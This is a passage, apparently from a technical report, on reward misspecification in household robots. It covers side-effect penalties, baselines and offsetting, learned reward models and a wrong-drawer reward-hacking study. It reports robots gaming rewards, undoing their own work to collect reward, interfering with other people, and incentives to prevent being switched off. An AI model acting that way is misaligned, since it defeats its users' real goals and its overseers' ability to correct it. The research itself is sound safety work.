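At first the owner benefits as the robot's score rises, so a short trial would look like a success. But as the robot keeps optimising, the owner ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated system for recommending content, where the designer cared about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the goal included, total utility eventually fell below its starting level.

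The paper's main theorem is that, under two conditions, the loss can be as large as you like, whatever algorithm the robot uses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the goal must be able to fall very low. The floor example doesn't meet the second condition, because care for belongings can't fall below zero and satisfaction never drops below 3.16.

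A home robot may not meet some of the other assumptions either. A clean floor and an intact vase mostly don't compete for anything, and in the earlier example they competed for only four seconds of the robot's time. The theorem also assumes that more of a listed attribute always improves the score. But "no dirt on the floor" is either true or false, so a robot that has achieved it gains nothing by diverting more effort from the rest of the house. Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody ever changes the goal, but a parent who comes home to a missing receipt can switch the robot off.

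Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that dropping some of these assumptions helps. If the robot keeps every attribute the goal leaves out constant, a suitable goal can guarantee that the person benefits whenever the robot's score rises. People can also keep revising the goal, which works in the model if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

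Employers had this problem long before robot designers did. An agreement with a human cleaner is an incomplete contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a reward function is one too. Some contracts are incomplete because they are badly drafted, but most would be incomplete anyway because covering every circumstance is impossible or too expensive.

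Rewards can have gaps for reasons similar to those that leave gaps in contracts. Parties leave a term out of a contract if they can't describe it in a usable way, and a designer leaves it out of a reward if no known technique would let the robot learn it. Parties also leave out terms that would be too expensive to enforce. Similarly, a designer may leave out a reward that engineers can't successfully deploy, such as one for putting receipts where the family can still find them next week.

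Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that perfect rewards are routinely unattainable, and that researchers should design for a lasting difference between what the robot pursues and what people want. If a decorator's contract doesn't mention the piano, custom and the threat of a lawsuit still give the decorator reason not to drip paint on it. If a robot's reward function omits the piano, nothing else keeps the robot from damaging it unless the designer adds a safeguard.

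### Penalties for changing the world

One candidate is a penalty for change in general, which would protect the piano without naming it. The main proposals date from 2016 to 2020 and belong to the history of the problem, but they show in detail why it is hard. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

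r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from that baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The simplest d is a distance, such as the number of objects that differ from the baseline. Such a distance is the same whether a cup has been moved to a new shelf or broken. Amodei and colleagues also warn that the choice of measure could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

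A second option is to base the penalty on whether the robot could return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it needs some time. The penalty is 1 − R(s; s′). But any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing its penalty.

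*Relative reachability* fixes this by counting all the states that the robot has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. For example, if a robot can stand at either end of a room containing two vases, each intact or broken, there are eight states. If we ignore travel time, the robot can reach all eight while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves two, for a penalty of 6/8, or 0.75.

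*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compares how well the robot could do on other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. If the values for three auxiliary goals are 10, 10 and 5 after doing nothing, but 10, 10 and 0 after breaking a vase, the penalty is λ × 5/25, or 0.2λ. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues think that a robot that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably also pursue the right one, once somebody has corrected its reward.

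This formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to do almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The last proposal comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reason that side effects matter because somebody may want the robot to do something else in the same place later. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The robot therefore earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

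r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a task that has become impossible contributes nothing. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the next goal.

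Amodei and colleagues considered going further and penalising a robot's ability to cause harm, which a cleaning robot would gain by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The measure they discuss, called empowerment, captures how precisely a robot controls its surroundings rather than how much it affects them, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment. Penalising empowerment could also give a robot a reason to smash a vase, because doing so removes its option to break the vase later.

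### What the tests found

Researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated boards where a robot moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. In the 2018 experiments, the simple reachability penalty failed on this board because the robot couldn't restore the exact starting position after either route. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the robot to take the longer route.

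Turner and colleagues ran their tests on five boards, and as few as five random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour. When the weight λ was small, side effects began to return, and when it was above 1, the robot never finished its task. The version that learned without a model of its surroundings also failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone, because the formula covered only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

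The 2020 experiments give the clearest comparison. The table shows the average number of side effects per attempt, except in the sushi column, which shows how often the robot interfered with someone else's meal. On the coin boards, the robot collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins, 2 boxes | 3 coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
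| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline, exact calculation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, with baseline, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the starting state protects the vase but doesn't help on the coin boards. Coins disappear when the robot collects them, so it can no longer return to that state, and the reward stops discouraging it from trapping boxes. The future-task reward with a baseline avoids every side effect when calculated exactly. But the exact method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it trapped about one box per attempt.

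The 2018 results also benefited from information that a homeowner couldn't provide. For each board, the researchers chose the β that scored best on a hidden measure that reflected what the designer really wanted and already counted the side effect. In 2020 they used a fairer rule, choosing the largest β that still let the robot complete its task.

Evidence from physical robots is hard to find. A 2020 follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli still used gridworlds, according to the future-tasks paper. Someone may have since tried such a penalty on a household robot, but there is no well-known result.

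### A change compared with what?

The sushi column concerns the choice of baseline, which causes as much trouble as the measure of change. If the baseline is the obvious one, the world as it was when the robot started, the robot loses points for every later difference, including those it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to prevent other people from changing things.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. The robot can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it. In a home, the same penalties would give a robot a reason to take a sandwich from a child or retrieve a newspaper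 that a parent had just thrown away.

The robot can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. On another board, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to the end and break it. The vase breaks in the world where the robot does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a lasting departure from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A cleaning robot with such a penalty might pick up the laundry, collect its reward and put the laundry back on the floor.

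A third baseline is reset at every step to what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This removes the reason for offsetting, but it can miss delayed harm. In an example from the 2020 paper, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. When it opens the door, the robot can predict the damage and take it into account. Once the door is open, however, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the baseline that runs from the start, which they had criticized two years earlier for encouraging offsetting.

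"Doing nothing" isn't always harmless or even easy to define. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the seat doesn't count as one. A robot ironing a shirt has the same problem, because the shirt burns if the robot stops moving.

### Cleaning is mostly irreversible change

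Even with a perfect baseline, these penalties suit cleaning badly. In the vase example, the short path scores 90 and the safe path 86, so a penalty on irreversible change must exceed 4 points to save the vase. Suppose the robot also earns 3 points for throwing away a sweet wrapper, which becomes irreversible once the rubbish lorry has collected it. A 5-point penalty saves the vase, but throwing away the wrapper would then lose the robot 2 points, so it leaves the wrapper on the floor. No single penalty per irreversible act both saves the vase and lets the robot throw away the wrapper.

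Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar contrast between breaking a vase and breaking eggs for an omelette. The weight β can be set so that the robot breaks the eggs but not the vase, because the omelette brings a large reward and the shortcut past the vase a small one. Housework consists of many small jobs, most of which bring less reward than an omelette. The designer could raise the reward for each wrapper to 6 points, but the robot would then also gain by throwing away a shop receipt it had classed as rubbish.

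Measuring the size of a change helps only if larger changes matter more. Relative reachability would correctly rank burning down the kitchen as worse than breaking a cup, because the fire removes far more options. But throwing away a receipt removes about as many options as throwing away a wrapper. If every future task is equally likely, "put the wrapper back on the rug" counts as much as "find the receipt for the shoes".

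Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people. That would probably help, but the weights would have to reflect which objects this family values, and the general penalty was supposed to remove the need to list those objects.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because the existing state of the world may reflect what people prefer. This is a good reason to leave the vase on its shelf, but a weaker reason to leave the coffee on the table and the laundry on the floor, since somebody asked for the house to be cleaned because they didn't like its existing state.

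A robot can avoid part of the problem by setting aside items it is unsure about instead of throwing them away, as a careful human cleaner does. Any of these penalties would be small for doing this, but the family then has to sort through the pile.

### How much harm should a household expect?

The same incomplete goal does more harm when a more capable robot pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two humanoid robots. One runs on an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, so it might change the world beyond recognition. In the paper's account, catastrophe comes from pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes with extraordinary competence.

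They prove a lower limit on how much a designer would have to specify to make such a goal safe:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ ε)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reward r̂ carries about the true one, r\*. V is the performance the designer requires, and ε is roughly what a robot would achieve by maximising a random reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. p is the highest chance that a capable robot, averaged over the environments it might face, could bring about any one outcome. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The designer then needs at least 233 bits when p is one in a hundred, and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. The requirement grows as p shrinks because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so must identify a great many.

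The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a broken vase is bad teaches the robot nothing about a broken lamp. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their extension lets a robot generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. A robot that could learn "don't break people's things" from a few examples might need far less information. The theorem also concerns goals that score outcomes, and the researchers treat imitating people as a different kind of objective. Many household robots today learn mostly by imitation.

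Another of their theorems is more encouraging for household robots. Under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can leave people better off than before if the robot's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Robot vacuums fit this description because their goal ignores nearly everything in the house, but they can do little to most of it. Marklund and colleagues also note that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they find it, though they can't list all the failures in advance.

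In a home, the robot's reach and permissions therefore matter as much as its intelligence. A robot vacuum can suck up an earring. With an arm, it could also empty a shelf, and with access to the bins and the family's shopping account, it could throw away belongings and spend the family's money. Speed matters too, because it limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. TidyBot took 15 to 20 seconds per object, or 1,440 to 1,920 objects in eight hours. If one in a hundred was something the family wanted and couldn't get back, they would lose 14 to 19 things in that time.

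Skill can also prevent harm. A more agile robot might get past the vase in 9 seconds without touching it, and would have no reason to break it. More skilled robots should have fewer clumsy accidents, but they will also find more shortcuts that the goal doesn't rule out.

None of this research estimates how often a real household robot would break or discard something because of a gap in its goal. The theorems describe robots that optimise far more thoroughly than any current machine, and researchers designed each gridworld to contain a harmful shortcut. Failures in those tests are still some evidence of a problem, because a penalty that makes a robot steal sushi on a tiny board can hardly be trusted in a kitchen. Successes are weaker evidence, because the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, and a home with just 30 movable objects and 10 places for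 each has 10³⁰ arrangements, counting only where the objects are.

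## How are rewards for household tasks made, and how do they fail?

A penalty for side effects only adjusts an existing task reward, and for most household jobs nobody knows how to write that reward. The peg-in-hole formula worked because the station could measure depth, force and time. A household robot has camera images, the angles of its joints and perhaps the force at its fingertips, and none of these measures whether a room is tidy.

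A person could watch every attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboReward* that real robots learning by trial and error usually depend on such human labels or on a hand-written formula that researchers tune by repeated experiment, as they did for driving. Both take a lot of work. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 5,040 attempts for a single training run in *CRITICHACK*. At half a minute per attempt, a person would need 42 hours to judge them all. Researchers have therefore tried several substitutes for a human judge.

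### Photographs of the finished job

A success classifier is a network that estimates from a camera image the probability that the job is done. The engineer photographs finished and unfinished end states, labels the photos, and trains the network to tell them apart. While the robot practises, it receives that probability as its reward, or 1 point whenever the probability passes a threshold. Luo and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes an example from 2018. Johannsmeier and Narang used this kind of reward to train a robot to insert memory modules.

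A classifier suits an assembly station, where images hardly vary, better than a living room, where they vary a great deal. It outputs a number for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose an engineer photographs tidy rooms in the morning and untidy ones in the evening. The classifier might learn to detect daylight, and a robot could then raise its score by opening the curtains. More photographs would fix this mistake, but a robot in training tries whatever raises its score, so it keeps producing scenes that the engineer never thought to photograph.

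Pass-or-fail scores also make learning slower. Lee and colleagues trained networks to score videos of three simulated tasks in different ways. Robots trained on a network's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true signal, but robots trained on a network's pass-or-fail scores did much worse.

### Reward code written by a language model

If the robot's surroundings supply measurements, a language model can write the reward formula. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several early systems. Language to Rewards (2023) and Text2Reward (2024) turned a written task description into a reward program. Eureka (2024) added a loop in which a robot trains on the program and the language model revises it using the results.

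For "put the mug in the dishwasher", such a program might compute

reward = 10 × (1 if the mug is in the rack, otherwise 0) − distance from mug to rack

People can read and correct this program, which they can't do with the inside of a neural network. But the program needs the mug's position, which isn't supplied in a real kitchen as it is in a simulator. It would also give the full reward for a mug standing upright in the rack but still half full of coffee. The language model may well have learned that somebody should empty the mug first, but it can only write that condition if the program has a variable for coffee. Zhang and colleagues warn that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour when the available variables omit something important.

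### Copying people without a reward

A robot that learns by imitating people doesn't need a written reward. The robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge learned from human demonstrations. Imitation gives a robot a good start on jobs such as folding, for which a reward formula would be very hard to write.

Copying demonstrations has two well-known limits, and *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives them as its reasons for going further. A small error takes the robot into a situation the demonstrators never met, where its next movement is likely to be worse, so errors build up. And a robot that only copies can at best do as well as the demonstrations, a limit *FORCE* (2026) calls the "imitation ceiling".

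Demonstrations also leave the goal unstated. If every demonstrator folds shirts into thirds, the robot learns to do the same, but the recordings don't show whether folding in half would have been a mistake or just as good. To improve by practice, the robot needs a way to tell a good attempt from a poor one.

### RoboReward's five-point scale

A reward model produces a reward by scoring a video of the robot against the instruction. The easiest way to get one is to use an existing vision-language model, which takes images and text together, without training it further. Some researchers used the similarity between a camera image and the words of the instruction as the reward. Others asked the model whether the video completes the task and used the probability of the answer "true". Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough indication of meaning rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

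Lee and colleagues instead trained a vision-language model, RoboReward, to produce rewards. It scores a whole attempt from 1, when the final scene shows no relevant change, to 5, when the scene meets every requirement. A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, consists almost entirely of successes, and a network trained only on successes could learn to output a score of 5 every time. The researchers therefore created failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, since the robot did move the pepper. They also cut videos short so that the task was visibly unfinished. RoboArena, a separate collection of robot trials, supplied natural failures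 that people had already scored. The final training set had 45,072 scored examples.

These invented failures cut the smaller version of RoboReward's average error from 1.450 points to 0.845 on a test set of 2,831 examples that people had checked.

The larger version of RoboReward had an average error of 0.665 points, slightly lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.691 and clearly lower than the 0.906 of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. RoboReward's error varied widely between robots and was 1.394 points for one two-armed robot.

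Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not practised. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward therefore gave most of the benefit of a human judge, at least for short jobs with a single named object.

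### Robometer learns from comparisons

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and body, including human videos, simulations and many failed attempts. The model estimates progress from 0 to 1 at each point in a video, and it estimates the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it picks the one in which the task was done better.

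For successful demonstrations, the progress label is simply the fraction of the video that has passed:

pₜ = t / T

Ten seconds into a 40-second demonstration, the progress label is 0.25, the fraction of time elapsed. This takes little computation, but elapsed time is only a proxy for progress. If the robot spends the first 30 seconds looking for a towel and the last ten folding it, the label reaches 0.75 before the first fold. Zhang and colleagues list this assumption of steady progress among the main weaknesses of current methods.

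A failed attempt has no such obvious label, because the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. The comparisons solve this problem because the researchers only need to know that a successful video is better than a failed one. They also played parts of videos backwards to show a robot undoing its work, and paired instructions with videos of other tasks, counting those pairs as no progress.

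To test the model, they asked how well its scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer's tau was 0.64 in the table of results and 0.66 in the text, compared with 0.47 and 0.50 for the two versions of RoboReward. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had a tau of 0.31.

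On a real arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while practice with RoboReward's reward raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

Robometer has weaknesses that matter in a home. It can't measure force or the firmness of a grip, so it can't score a failure caused by either until the result is visible. It works from a small number of frames and may not retain an important event in a long job. It also doesn't score safety. In failure-detection tests, it scored 0.81 on average, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 for folding a towel.

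### Practising after imitation

Many current household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers usually train it by imitation first and then improve it by reinforcement learning. *PF-RL* (2026) writes the usual objective as

J = E[Σ γᵗ R_succ(sₜ, l)]

where l is the instruction, R_succ is the reward for success at that instruction, and γ is the discount factor. The formula looks complete, but if l is "clean the house", R_succ has to settle everything the words leave open.

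Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, got R_succ from people. After each attempt, the robot's training data received a label for success or failure. Every time step costs the robot 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra amount at the end. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. The researchers use it to judge individual stretches of movement. Suppose it predicts 100 steps remaining, and after another 50 steps it predicts 30. The robot has done in 50 steps what the network expected to take 70, so those movements earn an advantage of

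−50 + (−30) − (−100) = 20

The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each movement labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is working, the researchers always set the label to "positive", which makes the policy produce the better kind of movement.

This more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for making espresso and folding a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved failures. The robot also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

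The researchers still had to decide what counted as folded laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, success meant folding one item and stacking it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. In a separate test with an orange T-shirt, the collar also had to face up, because the researchers wanted to see whether training could remove the robot's habit of leaving it face down. The method can train a robot to position the collar correctly once someone has included that requirement in the definition of success.

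Other systems reduce the work people do during training. *FORCE* uses a learned estimate of each action's value to decide which actions the policy should learn from, and needs no human corrections during practice. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see, to make the robot's movements match its visual plan more closely. This raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 75.1% on four real tasks, including one with a cup and one with a laptop. The robot will still do the wrong thing if its plan is wrong.

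### The wrong drawer

Researchers usually check a reward model by testing whether it scores successes above failures and whether the robot succeeds more often after training. Luo and colleagues found a case where a reward model passed both checks while the robot learned a mistake.

Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled that drawer out more than 20 mm further while the middle one stayed shut. Before reinforcement learning, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of the policy on different rewards and tested each copy from the same 512 starting positions.

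| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure is well within the margin of error, so training on the true signal raised only the success rate. Each case used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference in results came from the reward. Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt when Robometer's success score is high enough. In a related experiment on the same task, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts passed that test, but only 73% of successful ones did.

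The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. Over 120 trials, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training and 24.2% after training on Robometer's score. It also opened the right drawer more often, up from 10.8% to 17.5%, but still less often than the wrong one. When trained on the simulator's true signal instead, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and the right one in 20.0%.

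This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers normally look for it by checking whether real performance falls while the score keeps rising, but in this case real performance rose too.

### Why more success came with more mistakes

The explanation depends on how optimisation changes what a policy does. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. With such a penalty, the best possible new policy multiplies the frequency of each outcome by an amount that grows with its score:

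new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

When β is small, training pushes hard towards high scores, while a large β keeps the policy close to where it began. The following example uses the drawer policy's starting shares, β = 0.5 and illustrative scores.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 25% |
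| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 41% |

The products in the three rows (share times multiplier) add up to about 2.51, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Both kinds of drawer opening become more common, although the right drawer has the higher score. Attempts in which the robot achieved little or nothing become less common.

Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever it scores above the average for the attempts it can replace. In this example the average is 0.38 and opening the wrong drawer scores 0.75, so the robot learns to open the wrong drawer more often, even if opening the right one scores higher.

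Robometer's actual average scores followed the same pattern, at 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 over all attempts. The formula is approximate for a full training run, because a robot can also learn movements it has never made before.

The two usual checks passed for related reasons. Luo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer this was 85%, but about five in six failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer attempts alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The check on the policy passed because the robot did succeed more often.

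When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the Robometer model still gave higher scores to videos in which the robot opened the middle one.

Harder training can make results worse, because if the wrong outcome gets the highest scores, a policy trained to maximize its score will eventually produce that outcome more often and succeed less. This happened in two runs of a simplified version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise for the policy. Wrong-drawer openings came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

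### Putting the other objects back

Researchers can use the formula before training starts, because it requires only the untrained policy's attempts and their scores. They run the policy, label the outcomes, score the videos and check whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they compete with.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the red cube. The researchers predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, and there training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it eliminated them. The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training.

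Their fix changes the video that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the final scene, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its starting position, so Robometer scores a scene in which nothing useful has happened. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes changed little.

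In the earlier calculation, lowering the wrong drawer's score from 0.75 to 0.20 would change the final shares to about 41% right drawer, 10% wrong drawer and 49% other failures. In the real training runs with the repaired reward, success rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the true signal, and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and there were no more wrong-cube stacks.

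A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers a little, so they got no reward either.

### Chores are full of outcomes that look like progress

Opening the wrong drawer does little harm, but in many other household mistakes the robot also does the right kind of thing to the wrong object. It might throw away the receipt for the shoes instead of the one for the sandwich, or put the hand-wash mug in the dishwasher with the others. On video, each of these mistakes looks like a chore done well.

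This problem especially affects a clumsy robot, because its average score is low and almost any competent-looking mistake scores higher. A better robot still has the problem, but in a different form. If it gets the right object 80% of the time, gets the wrong one 10% of the time, and fails outright the other 10%, then training with the illustrative scores and β from the drawer example cuts outright failures to about 3% but leaves wrong-object mistakes at about 10%. Most of its remaining errors would then be ones that the reward model barely detects.

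The repair would be difficult to use for an open request because it depends on a simulator that can put objects back and an instruction that names the objects to be moved. "Open the middle drawer" names the drawer, but "Clean the house" doesn't name any of the things in the house, so the program would put everything back and the reward model would score an untouched room. A developer could first have a language model break the request into steps that name objects, but that model would then have to make decisions such as which receipt to throw away.

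A real home also has no true signal for comparison. Luo and colleagues could measure the damage because their simulator recorded how far each drawer had moved, but no simulator records whether a family still wanted a piece of paper. A company could train its robots in simulated homes, as these researchers did before using the physical arm, but someone would first have to decide which simulated receipts matter.

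### Can better reward models close the gap?

Reward models are improving, and there is good evidence that this helps. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. In one real task, Robometer handled the wrong-object mistakes that had misled RoboReward. Liang and colleagues then trained Robometer further on 11,000 recordings from a collection of robot failures and corrections, and it went from ordering the collection's attempts fairly well (a tau of 0.44) to very well (0.80).

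An inaccurate score can still be useful. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place camera images on an eleven-step scale of progress. It chose the correct step 13.9% of the time, and its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test images were spread evenly over the scale, always predicting 0.5 would have given a slightly smaller average error. Even so, rewards from the model improved simulated robots that had learned by imitation, and using its scores to weight demonstrations improved real robots on all four tasks tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that a better policy doesn't prove the reward measures progress accurately.

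Average accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular mistake will spread. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that large reward models can also misjudge scenes that mean the same thing but look different, which matters for a product that has to work in thousands of differently furnished homes. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on harder examples, in which the robot does the requested action to another object in the same scene. That would probably fix the mistake with the drawers, and might also fix the one with the mug if the label on the bottom is visible.

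The check before training looks even more useful because it took only 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a training run. That is few enough for a person to label the videos by hand where there is no simulator. The evidence so far comes from two short tasks and one physical arm, with mistakes that the researchers had defined beforehand. Some household mistakes are harder to label, because anyone watching a video can see that the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only someone in the family could tell that it had thrown away the wrong receipt.

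## Can a robot learn the goal from the people it works for?

When only the family knows which receipt matters, a robot has to learn that from them. A robot built on Russell's standard model has no reason to try, because it treats its stated goal as complete. Instead, a robot could treat whatever people provide as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know. That evidence can be a reward function, an instruction, a correction or even the arrangement of the furniture.

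The two approaches differ most when the stated goal leaves something out. If a reward function doesn't mention receipts, a robot that treats the function as evidence can account for the chance that the designer forgot them.

### A reward written for places without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes the reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot is then used somewhere with lava. Because the reward has no penalty for lava, a robot that maximises the reward literally may drive straight through it.

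Their method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she was thinking of:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w\* is the set she really wants, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. ξ is a route the robot would take there if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) counts what the route contains, such as squares of grass. E averages over the possible routes. The number β expresses how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward to the goal:

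P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

P(w\*) is what the robot believed before it saw Alice's reward. No route in M̃ crosses lava, so the first formula gives the same result whether Alice's true weight on lava is 0 or −100. The robot can therefore learn a lot about grass from her reward, but nothing about lava.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step and considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that it would lose 100 points for crossing lava.

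| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 100 |
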